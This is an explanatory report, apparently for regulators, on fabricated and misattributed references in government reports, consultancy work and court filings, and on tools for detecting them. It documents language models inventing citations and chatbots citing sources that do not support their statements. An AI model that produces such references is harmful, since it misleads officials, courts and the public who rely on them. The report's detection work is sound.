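News24 found a second case within days. Its reporters could not verify large parts of the reference list in South Africa's revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the cabinet had recently approved. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) summarises their findings. Some titles did not exist, and others were real but had the wrong authors and dates. Some references combined parts of two untraceable sources, and reports attributed to international institutions had links to pages that did not exist.

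The Department of Home Affairs suspended a chief director and a director. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, it explained that someone seemed to have generated the policy paper's reference list and attached it afterwards, because nothing in the body of the paper cited it. The department withdrew only the list and maintained that the text still accurately stated government policy.

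If the department is right about how the list came to be there, removing the references was reasonable, because they supported no particular sentence. But readers can't check whether sources support the claims in a white paper whose text cites nothing, and the made-up list gave the impression that they could. The department described the errors as apparent AI hallucinations but had not yet established how they got there.

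### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of why American children have so much chronic disease. It was meant to be the scientific basis for a later strategy on food, chemicals and medicines. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the assessment's more than 500 references were to studies that did not exist. Reporters had contacted researchers named in the references, including the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had not written the paper listed under her name.

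NOTUS also found real studies that the commission had described wrongly. Mariana Figueiro, a sleep researcher, said one footnote in the report gave the wrong journal for one of her studies (a misattributed reference) and cited it as evidence about children, although the participants were college students (an unsupported citation).

The White House described the problems as formatting errors and replaced the report with a corrected version. It did not say that anyone had used AI, but there is strong evidence that someone did. According to iAfrica, the *Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", a marker often regarded as a sign of ChatGPT use. This suggests that someone copied those addresses from ChatGPT. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT also invented the seven studies, though that is the most likely explanation. Without an admission, the case should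 be classed as suspected.

### ENISA's threat reports

Governments and companies use the annual cyberattack survey from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to plan their defences. The 2025 edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), covers 4,875 incidents and relies mainly on public sources, which it cites in footnotes. Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany became suspicious when they read this report and another that ENISA published a month later. Many passages seemed inconclusive to them, and some of the source links did not work. According to *Der Spiegel*, as cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong, or about 5%.

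A dead link is poor evidence of fabrication because websites often move their pages. The researchers had a better clue in the address of one link, which supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address contained "APT29", a name other security firms use, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. Someone copying the address from a browser could not have made this mistake, but a language model guessing the address easily could have.

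ENISA admitted to *Der Spiegel* that there were "deficiencies", blamed human error and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". The South African explanation was similar, and both are plausible, since a model that polishes prose can also alter or add references, as Topaz found. But ENISA's admission that it used AI for editing does not explain how each faulty link arose.

The agency reissued the report in January 2026, about three months after it first appeared. George notes that the revised version corrected some of the links. The new file is still dated October 2025 on its cover, but its contents page lists a "Log history" at the end. Anyone checking a footnote from this report therefore needs to know which version it came from.

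Expert review did not prevent this. Boutemeur and colleagues thank several networks of national officials and security specialists for "feedback and validation". These reviewers probably knew the subject as well as anyone in Europe, but they had presumably been asked about the analysis rather than the footnotes. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who found the errors, said that a single click would have been enough. That is true of each footnote, but checking them all would have taken 492 clicks. A search of Crossref would not have covered these sources, which were web pages and company reports.

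### Deloitte's reports for Australia and Newfoundland

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that it attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. He identified up to 20 errors in the report, including an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported them in August.

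The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reference list had shrunk from 141 entries to 127. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee. The firm did not say that the model had caused the errors, so its role in them is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Both the department and the firm maintained that the recommendations were unaffected.

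Rudge disputed this by pointing out that Deloitte had in some places replaced one false reference with several real ones. Rudge argued that the original claim therefore could not have rested on any particular source. This is a good argument, because an author who had read a paper and garbled its title would only need to correct the title. Replacing the reference with several new papers suggests that the author looked for support after the claim was already in print. The claim may still be true, but a corrected reference list is weak evidence that it was properly researched.

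The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with shortages of health workers, and released it in May 2025. In November a local news site, *The Independent*, reported that the plan contained at least four references to papers that did not exist. One listed the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada said it had not used AI to write the plan but had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by the plan's conclusions.

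This admission is more specific than ENISA's or the Australian firm's because it directly links AI to the citations. It also fits the habit, which Topaz considered typical, of looking for a citation after making the claim.

### Submissions by outsiders

There are far fewer documented cases of outsiders misleading a public body with false references. In two of them, the evidence of AI use is unusually clear because the people responsible admitted it. One concerned a law on AI-generated media, but neither involved a response to a consultation on AI rules.

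In 2023 a group of accounting academics sent a submission to an Australian Senate committee that was investigating the conduct of consultancies. The submission argued for breaking up the four largest firms and cited scandals in which those firms had supposedly taken part. Several of the scandals had never happened or had involved other firms. The submission linked KPMG to a wage scandal at the 7-Eleven chain that had supposedly led several KPMG partners to resign. It also accused KPMG of failures as the auditor of the Commonwealth Bank, which KPMG had not audited at the time, and said Deloitte was being sued over its audit of a building company that Deloitte had never audited.

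The firms knew who their clients were, so they recognised the errors and complained to the committee. James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University and one of the authors, took responsibility in a letter. He had used Google's Bard chatbot for the first time and had not checked its output. The authors apologised, but Guthrie maintained that their case for reform still stood.

The false claims were about events, so searching for the titles in a reference list would not have exposed them. The harm was also more direct than in most of the government cases. A fabricated paper usually supports a general point that may well be true, whereas this submission accused named companies of specific misconduct, and parliamentary privilege protected it from a defamation suit. If the companies had been less alert or had fewer resources, the committee might have repeated the allegations in its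 own report.

The other case is *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against using deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images, audio or video, to influence elections. In November 2024 the state's attorney general, defending the law, filed a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, to help show that deepfakes are a real danger. About two weeks later the challengers' lawyers told the court that they could not find one of the studies the declaration cited. The journal was real, but the pages in the reference belonged to unrelated articles.

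Hancock then checked the declaration and reported two fabricated references and a third that gave the wrong authors for a real article. He explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had left "[cite]" in the text as a reminder to add a source. The model had apparently treated this as an instruction. He stood by the substance of the declaration and offered a corrected version with real sources.

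In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected version because the false citations had destroyed the witness's credibility. The state still won that stage of the case, because the judge declined on other grounds to suspend the law. The exclusion depended heavily on the setting, since a declaration is sworn evidence and the other side has lawyers whose job is to attack it. A comment in a regulatory docket may be neither sworn nor checked by an opponent.

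These two cases also suggest that expertise does not protect against the problem. Guthrie's group were accounting academics writing about accounting firms, and Hancock was an authority on misinformation, so both knew enough to recognise the errors if they had checked.

### Who finds the errors

The table compares how the errors came to light. The last column separates what the people responsible have admitted from what others have inferred.

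| Document | Errors reported | Who found them | Time from release to exposure | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | At least 6 of 67 references | Article One and News24 | 2 weeks | ChatGPT editing admitted; origin of the references unsettled |
| South African white paper | Large parts of the list | News24 | Soon after cabinet approval | Suspected by the department |
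| US children's health report | 7 nonexistent studies among more than 500 references | NOTUS | 1 week | Suspected, from markers in web addresses |
| ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 footnotes | University researchers | At most about 3 months | AI editing admitted |
| Deloitte, Australia | Up to 20 errors of various kinds | A legal academic | Under 2 months | Use admitted; role in the errors inferred |
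| Deloitte, Newfoundland | At least 4 references | *The Independent* | 6 months | Use for some citations admitted |
| Australian Senate submission | Several false allegations | The accused firms | Uncertain | Admitted as the cause |
| Hancock declaration | 3 references | Opposing lawyers, then Hancock | 2 weeks | Admitted as the cause |

In all eight cases, an outsider pointed out the false references after the document had been published or filed. Journalists did so in four cases, academics in two, and people whom the document threatened in two. As far as is known, none of them used specialised software. They searched for titles, clicked on links and asked the supposed authors and editors. Two of the discoveries began when a reader who knew the field noticed something odd, such as a book that a colleague would not have written or a name that Microsoft does not use.

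When an official finds a false reference before publication, they delete it and nobody outside hears about it. We therefore see only the failures, and we can't tell from them how often official review catches false references. The cases do show that approval by a minister, a cabinet or a panel of specialists doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked up the sources.

The same selection affects which documents appear in the table. Reporters are more likely to check a national AI policy or a White House report than one of dozens of comments in a docket, so the shortage of cases from outside submissions is weak evidence that they contain fewer false references. Discoveries also come in clusters. News24 turned to the white paper within a week of its story on the AI policy. In Newfoundland, *The Independent* examined the Deloitte plan about two months after CBC News had found at least 15 apparently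 nonexistent sources in the province's education strategy. Once a newsroom knows what to look for, it finds more, so the number of cases found in a government's documents depends as much on the newsroom's scrutiny as on the documents themselves.

Documents with many false references are also easier to catch than those with one or two, and someone who looked up five references at random would probably have missed even the six in the South African list. The 9% and 5% rates in the South African policy and the ENISA report therefore don't show how common false references are in official documents in general. Unsupported citations are probably even more underrepresented, since exposing one takes a reader who knows what the study tested, as Figueiro did.

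Estimating the true rate would require checking documents that nobody had complained about. The South African Department of Home Affairs has commissioned a similar check. One of the two law firms it appointed is to review every policy document the department has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the department publishes the results, including the number of documents with no false references, they would give a rate for one public body.

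## Checking whether a cited work exists

The journalists and academics who exposed those documents looked up references one at a time. A regulator with hundreds of submissions, or a law firm reviewing years of a ministry's policy papers, will want software to clear the references that are plainly fine so that people only have to check the rest. Software does this fairly well, but it is much worse at identifying which of the remaining references are false. One researcher who relied on software for this published an estimated fabrication rate more than a hundred times higher than the rate he later found in the same papers.

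### The steps of the check

Checking tools follow roughly the same steps in the same order. The steps below follow the algorithm in *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026), a study of AI survey papers, but add a comparison of authors.

1. The software finds the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier.
2. If the entry has a DOI, the software looks up the title registered under that code. If the two titles are close, the work exists. If they are very different, the DOI belongs to something else, and the software notes the mismatch and carries on.
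3. If the entry has an arXiv number, the software fetches the paper's title from arXiv and compares it in the same way. It tries both the first and the latest title, because researchers sometimes rename their preprints.
4. If no identifier has settled the matter, the software searches indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and keeps the closest result. A close match at this stage, after an identifier has failed, points to a real work with a faulty identifier.
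5. The software compares the cited authors with those on the record it has found.
6. A person looks at whatever remains.

Checking only whether a reference's DOI works misses most false references. On *HALLMARK*, a test set of 2,526 real and false references (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a tool that did only this check caught 22% of the false references and wrongly flagged 4% of the real ones.

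Comparing titles alone isn't enough. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched recent computing education papers for references with demonstrably false details and confirmed 30. In 17 of them, the title was real but at least some of the listed authors were wrong, so a title check alone would have passed them.

İlter's algorithm sorts the references that remain in step 6 before anyone reads them. It puts web pages, software and datasets in one group and partial title matches in another. It also separates references that no search could find from those it could not check because a service failed to answer. Such failures are common because many services slow down or refuse automated queries. During İlter's work, one index was unusable and arXiv's title search stopped partway through. A tool that records an unanswered query as "not found" makes a real work look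 suspicious.

### When two titles count as the same

Real references contain typos, dropped subtitles and odd punctuation, so the software needs a rule for a "close" match. İlter uses a title similarity ratio, and so do Sakai and colleagues in their audit of computational linguistics papers. It depends on the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other:

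similarity = 100 × (1 − distance ÷ length of the longer title)

The invented face-matching paper, "Error Rates of Face Matching in Low Light", has a title of 41 characters, counting spaces. Suppose a submission cites "Error Rates of Face Matching at Night". Changing the first title into the second takes seven edits: two substitutions to turn "in" into "at", four deletions to remove "Low" and the space after it, and one substitution to turn the "L" of "Light" into "N". The similarity is therefore 100 × (1 − 7/41), or 82.9. İlter treats a score of 85 or more as a match, a score below 50 as no match, and anything in between as a partial match. This reference is a partial match, so it would go to a person.

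If the submission cites the right title but the software loses the spaces when it reads the PDF, the result is "ErrorRatesofFaceMatchinginLowLight". That is seven deletions, and the score is again 82.9, so a checker can't tell from the ratio whether a title was altered or was damaged when the software read the PDF.

Title matching can also accept fabricated references. "Error Rates of Face Matching in Dim Light" is three substitutions away from the real title and scores 92.7. No such paper exists, but the title would pass İlter's threshold and the stricter threshold of 90 that Sakai and colleagues use. "Street Cameras after Dark: A Five-City Audit", which is wholly invented, scores below 50 against the real title, so a title search would probably not find the paper whose authors and journal the fabricated reference copied.

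### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January 2026 İlter published the first version of his study of 50 recent surveys of research on language models and generative AI. Software extracted 5,514 citations from the PDFs and could not trace 939 of them, or 17.0%. İlter called these "phantoms" and wrote that nearly one in five citations led nowhere. But he attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to errors in reading the text, which already gave reason to doubt that claim.

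A reader's question led him to check again. In the second version, from November 2026, he read the references of the same 50 papers from their source files, the text from which authors produce a PDF. He judged 13 of the 9,012 references fabricated or probably fabricated (0.14%). None of the 939 phantoms was among the 13.

İlter traced the first figure to several separate faults:

- Damaged text accounted for most of the phantoms. When PDF extraction removed spaces or broke lines, titles no longer resembled their records. Of the 737 phantoms with a weak title match, the new audit automatically verified 518 as real works.
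- The software also misread DOIs. It looked for a pattern of characters that didn't reliably stop where the DOI did, so if a space was missing it swallowed the words that followed. Of 154 "broken links", 116 had extra text attached, 33 were cut short, and the other five looked like complete identifiers. The first version had counted all of them as hallucinated.
- Some phantoms were never references. For 208 of the 939, İlter found no corresponding entry in the source bibliography. They were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.
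- The software extracted nothing at all from 16 of the 50 papers. These held 3,079 references, including nine of the 13 fabrications, so the first version could not have found most of what it was looking for.

İlter also misinterpreted the result. In the first version, he left another 1,780 citations as "unknown", assumed three in ten of these were also phantoms, and concluded the true rate could be 26.7%. The new audit verified 1,172 of the unknown citations and found no fabrication among the rest. He had also described the rate as steady over 16 months, but the papers spanned only four and a half months. He has withdrawn the 17.0% rate as a measure of untraceable citations, the claim that the trend was stable, and a projection of how quickly the literature would decay.

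The new figure is far more credible but still imprecise. With 13 cases in 9,012, the standard 95% interval is about 0.08% to 0.25%, and the real uncertainty is larger because nine of the cases came from three papers. İlter made every judgement alone. For 280 of his 326 verdicts on doubtful references, he relied on the record the software had found and his knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. Four references remain unresolved. His rate is about a third of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv as a whole, which they based on the rise in unmatched titles since 2022. The two rates could still be consistent, since İlter studied one kind of paper and counted only references he could show to be fabricated.

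Regulators rarely receive source files, but they can avoid much of this trouble by asking for reference lists as plain text with identifiers.

### Fabrications that look like real papers

Even with clean text, the automated check was poor at finding fabrications. İlter's first pass through the source files flagged 49 references, of which only five were fabricated. It missed the other eight, which he found in a second pass that compared authors as well as titles and relied heavily on his own judgement.

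Most of the fabrications were chimeric, combining a real piece of research with a title, authors, a venue and an identifier that were plausible for the topic but did not belong together. The real research included RepE (a technique for reading and steering a model's internal states), the ContrastiveMix method, and work by Schramowski and colleagues on a "moral direction" in language models. A reader who recognised the name of the method and the conference would have had little reason to check further. Even the first part of the DOI, which identifies the publisher, could be correct.

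Two of the chimeric references included the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. A tool that tests only whether the number works would pass both. A person might also pass them if they clicked the link, found a real paper on the right topic and attributed the different title to careless typing.

Comparing authors helped only a little. The second pass produced a group of 67 references with similar titles but different authors, and only four of these were fabricated. Five chimeric references were not in the group because their titles had changed so much that the search never found the original, so there were no authors to compare. The software had classed two others as harmless variants of a real title.

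İlter also found four references to real works with altered details, which he did not count as fabrications. One had the correct arXiv number for a paper on faults in power grids but a different title and different author initials. It's hard to say why he classed this reference as misattributed but the two others with correct arXiv numbers as chimeric, and another checker might have sorted them differently. If those two were classed as misattributed, the number of fabrications would fall from 13 to 11.

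Another of the four credited a *Nature* feature on generative AI to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. İlter noticed that this name, which looks invented, resembles the credit of the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca. A program that collects bibliographic details had probably picked up the wrong line. The chimeric references are harder to explain as innocent mistakes, because the same invented co-authors recur on different entries. İlter considers a language model a plausible source but does not claim to have shown it.

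### Judging a reference by its wording alone

All these methods compare a reference with an outside record. Naser instead tried to detect hallucinated citations from their text alone. He extracted 27 features from each citation in his study of language models, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and the form of the DOI, and trained a classifier to separate verified citations from hallucinated ones. The hallucinated citations had shorter author lists and slightly more recent dates, and 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the verified ones.

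Naser's best classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.876. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen hallucinated citation a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen verified one. When he tested the classifier on the output of a model it had not seen in training, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. The clues therefore carry over from one model to another, though unevenly.

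The classifier is less useful than these scores suggest. Its labels come from Naser's strict matching rule, which counted many real works as hallucinated, so the classifier partly detects garbled references. It was also trained on raw chatbot answers, whereas people write or correct most of the references in a submission. It would tend to flag many real references in policy documents, since a government report typically has one institutional author and a recent date.

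Naser proposes the classifier as a first filter that could cut the number of database searches by 40–60%. This might help someone with millions of references to process. A regulator would still have to look up every reference it flagged, and could not reasonably question a reference on the grounds that its author list is short.

### How accurate the tools are

GPTZero sells a checker that searches the web and academic databases for each cited work. The company told Fortune (2026) that the checker is more than 99% accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure when false references are rare. A checker that never flagged anything would have been 99.86% accurate on İlter's 9,012 references. A buyer needs to know what share of false references the checker catches and what share of real ones it wrongly flags.

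Three teams have tested tools that other people built. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, collected references from real papers and checked them by hand. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, took real references and altered one detail at a time. Badalova and Mayr ran five free tools on 104 hand-checked references from three documents. One of the five was RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit of conference papers.

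| Tool | Tested by | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 338 of 467 (72%) | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) |
| GPTZero | Li and colleagues, from PDFs | 757 of 1,122 (67%) | 372 of 1,001 (37%) |
| Hallucinator | Li and colleagues, from PDFs | 212 of 800 (27%) | 99 of 579 (17%) |
| Hallucinator | Li and colleagues, from BibTeX | 283 of 1,156 (24%) | 31 of 1,023 (3%) |
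| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

Hallucinator's results depend heavily on the test. It judges a reference by its title and authors, so it misses the many references in which Li and colleagues changed only the year, venue or page number. That is reasonable for a tool meant to find works that don't exist. Its false alarms rose from 3% to 17% when it had to read PDFs instead of clean BibTeX entries.

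Some of the other figures also need care. Shi and Li each lead a team with a rival tool to promote. Badalova and Mayr used a small sample, in which one document contained 26 of the 33 problem references. They also counted faults, such as a wrong DOI, that some tools aren't designed to detect. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one conference series, which may explain its poor result.

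The tools also differ in which subjects they cover. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which cover all subjects. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) presents a lighter program. According to Badalova and Mayr, it relies on stored copies of three databases centred on computer science and related fields. It would therefore be a poor choice for checking a submission that cites law journals.

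Developers report better results for their own newest systems. The system that Li and colleagues built flagged 929 of 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated, and marked the other 28 as uncertain. It wrongly flagged 7% of real references in PDFs the team constructed and 3% of real BibTeX entries. The system by Shi and colleagues caught 95% of false references and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones. Nobody else has yet confirmed these figures. Some evaluations don't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests a checker on 100 known fabrications and no real references, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

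Asking a general chatbot to judge references is risky. Kim and colleagues tested twelve language models without search and found that they wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of real references. Rewording the prompt could shift a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Most models also wrongly flagged papers more often if they were published after the model's training ended. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. This is a serious weakness for checking AI policy, which depends on recent work. Two Anthropic models did not have this problem, so newer models may be less prone to it.

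When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool for checking references against a database, it caught 99% of the false references but also flagged 43% of the real ones, more than three times its rate without the tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, although every index lacks many real papers. It worked better to have ordinary software settle the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a model. This caught 99% of false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of real ones. The team calls this result an upper bound on performance because it developed the software alongside the test.

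Even this system would produce mostly false alarms. Applied to İlter's 9,012 references, it would flag about 330 real ones along with the 13 fabrications, and someone would have to review them all. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references were false, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker in their main comparison would be correct.

The number of flags in a document is more informative than any single flag. In the audit by Sakai and colleagues, 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a false one, compared with 14% of papers with two flags, 41% with three, and 77% with four or more. İlter's study showed that reading errors also cluster, so the count is useful only if the software has extracted the reference list properly. Regulators can still use the count to decide which documents to review first, but it won't help with the typical case of one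 invented reference in an otherwise careful submission.

### Why real works look false

Damaged text is the best-documented cause of false alarms. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a widely used program for reading references, sometimes recovered only about 10 of 50 entries because a page break disrupted its parsing. In tests by Li and colleagues, a rule-based parser read the authors' names correctly in 86% of entries, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98%.

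The database record can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed to differ from those in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In 229 cases, the reference was correct and the library's data were wrong. One record split the surname "Chesñevar" in two with a stray space and dropped the accent. Another 188 references were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee reports, which people cite in many different ways. Only 225 had a real error in the author list, most often a missing name.

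An automated check can flag a real paper as nonexistent if the citation translates its title. The organisers of the AI conference ICLR (2026) reported a "significant false positive rate" in their automated check and gave the example of authors who had translated a paper's title into English when the index held only the original title.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
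| Grey literature | No index covers the report, standard or system card | The issuing body's website or an archived copy |
| Non-English sources | The author translated the title or spelled a name differently | A search for the original title |
| Renamed preprints | The title changed between versions | The preprint's version history |
| Damaged PDF text | Spaces, line breaks or parts of an identifier are missing | A person reading the original page |
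| Errors in the index | The record lacks authors or has mangled accents | The publisher's page or the work itself |
| Very recent works | The index has not caught up | The publisher's or author's website |
| Unregistered DOIs | ACM's library displays some codes, beginning 10.5555, that nobody has registered | A search by title |
| Failed queries | The service was busy or refused the request | Another attempt later |

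Several of these causes are probably more common in submissions on AI policy, which often cite websites, than in the research papers developers use to test their tools. Two of them apply to a system card for a new model, which is both grey literature and very recent. Li and colleagues give such sources a separate verdict, "potential", which means that the software cannot determine whether they are real. A regulator's tool needs a similar verdict, because if the only options were "real" and "fake", its results for most citations would be guesses.

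### What would show that a reference is fabricated

A failed search shows only that the databases searched returned no match for the text entered. It is weak evidence that a work does not exist, because searches for real works often fail too. In İlter's first pass, 10% of the flagged references were fabricated. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of 464 candidates (6%), and Sakai and colleagues confirmed a false reference in 10% of the papers they flagged. The three studies used different rules, but roughly nine in ten flags in each were false alarms.

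Better evidence comes from details in the reference that someone can prove wrong. Denny and colleagues called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and the reference contained demonstrably false information. One such reference cited page 974 of a conference volume in which no paper starts on that page, and none of its listed authors had written the paper with that title. Sakai and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two wrong details could be enough.

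Checking the cited volume or asking the journal's editor can usually establish whether a journal article exists, as in News24's check of the South African policy. A DOI that leads to a different paper is much weaker evidence that the cited work is fabricated. İlter found 30 real works cited with identifiers that belonged to something else, more than twice the number of fabrications.

Finding a record doesn't prove that the work exists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the blogger Tay describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. A checker should therefore open the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it, though even a working DOI can belong to a fake article.

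Strict rules let some fabrications through. An invented reference with no page numbers, no DOI and an obscure report as its source gives a checker nothing to disprove. İlter acknowledges that he would have recorded such a case as "not found". The simplest test for these references is to ask the submitter for a copy. Someone who has read a report can usually produce it or say where they got it, even if no index lists it. If they can't, the regulator can decline to rely on the source without deciding whether anyone invented it.

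## Checking whether a real source supports the claim and can be trusted

Even a perfect check that cited works exist would miss the most common serious citation error, which is citing a real work that does not support the claim at all. About one citation in twelve in medical journals has this error, roughly thirty times the rate of fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central. Other citations accurately describe a real paper that nobody should rely on, because its journal has retracted it, its data are suspect or a machine wrote it.

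### How often people misreport their sources

Medical researchers have checked each other's citations since the 1980s. They usually pick references at random from a few journals, read the cited works and judge whether each one backs the text. They call a mismatch a "quotation error", even if the author only paraphrased the source. In a major error, the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it. One early study found articles that described immediate memory as intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error is a wrong detail that leaves the meaning more or less unchanged. The same study found an article that reported "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

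*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error and 11.9% had a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations and estimated error rates of 16.9% overall and 8.0% for major errors.

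The lower figures reflect a different way of counting and don't show that authors became more careful. Most of the earlier studies divided errors by the number of references, which inflates the rate because authors cite the average reference about one and a half times in the text and can misreport it each time. The update divided errors by the number of citations in the text, and estimated that number where a study had not reported it. This method gives 17.0% for the original 28 studies, and the update found no improvement in four decades. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) also counted errors per citation and found a rate of 14.5% for original research articles.

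Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. Some of this variation comes from the checkers. Two people who check the same citations usually agree fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But agreement was much weaker on minor errors in the one study in the 2015 review that reported it separately, with a kappa of 0.26. People can tell when a source has nothing to do with a claim, but they often disagree about whether an author has exaggerated what the source says.

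Nobody has measured this rate in submissions on AI rules. The comments that Tran and colleagues analysed contain roughly 5,300 citations of research articles. If the medical rate of major errors applied to them, about 420 would be unsupported, while about 14 would be fabricated at Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central. The true number of unsupported citations could well be higher, because people who write comments want to persuade and face no peer review, whereas most of the 46 studies examined peer-reviewed research articles. One of the 46 examined mental health policy documents.

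### Why accurate references end up behind wrong claims

Baethge and Jergas attribute many quotation errors to accidents. Authors in a hurry misread a paper, or rewrite a sentence and leave the old reference at the end. Others cite a review article for a finding from one of the studies it reviews. The update found these "secondary quotations" in 5.3% of citations and counted them as errors, partly because they are often inaccurate themselves. An official who cites a consultancy's report for the finding about face matching at night is also making a secondary quotation.

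Language models can also misattribute claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A model can therefore write a sentence from memory and link to a page on the same topic that doesn't contain the claim.

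The best-known measurement of this problem comes from SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether the sources cited in chatbots' medical answers support the answers' statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues described its method in the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). GPT-4 wrote a question based on a medical web page, and a chatbot answered it with links to sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into single statements and compared each one with every linked page. A statement passed if any of the pages supported it, even if the chatbot had cited a different page for it.

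Many answers failed even this lenient test. In the published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported.

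Newer models probably do better than these old ones, but they still make many errors. According to *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on an orthopaedics exam, yet a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented, including some cited for correct answers. A sound conclusion in a submission is therefore weak evidence that its references are sound.

Some mismatches between a claim and its source are obvious from the source's date. *LLMs are metaphor machines* discusses an article that cites a 2002 report for the claim that AI could help preserve indigenous languages. The report never mentions AI, yet other scholars had cited the article 114 times by July 2026.

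### The support check, step by step

A person can check whether a source supports a claim using only the submission and a copy of the source. Software follows much the same steps.

1. **Isolate the claim.** One sentence may contain several claims with different references, so the checker notes which words each reference is meant to support. Words such as "may" or "suggests" belong to the claim, because a cautious statement needs less evidence than a confident one.
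2. **Find the passage.** The checker looks through the full text, including tables and footnotes, for the part that bears on the claim. An abstract often leaves out the conditions under which a finding holds.
3. **Judge the support.** The passage may support the claim fully, partly or not at all. The checker uses only what is in the source, even if they know from elsewhere that the claim is true.
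4. **Record the passage.** The checker notes the page, the version of the document, the words relied on and the verdict. A colleague can then confirm the judgement in a minute or two without repeating the search.

Here is how a checker might judge three claims that all cite Okafor and Lindqvist's 2023 paper.

| Claim in the submission | What the paper contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial systems made twice as many errors at night as by day | This finding | Full support |
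| Face-matching systems make twice as many errors at night | Results for three systems only | Partial support |
| Face matching fails more often for women at night | No comparison of women with men | No support |

Most problems arise with the middle verdict. To address them, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sensibly instructs its automated judge to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit when the choice between two is unclear. The judge must also report whether the claim overstates something in the source or adds something the source doesn't mention. This distinction is useful to a regulator because a submitter can fix an overstatement by rewording it but needs another source for an addition.

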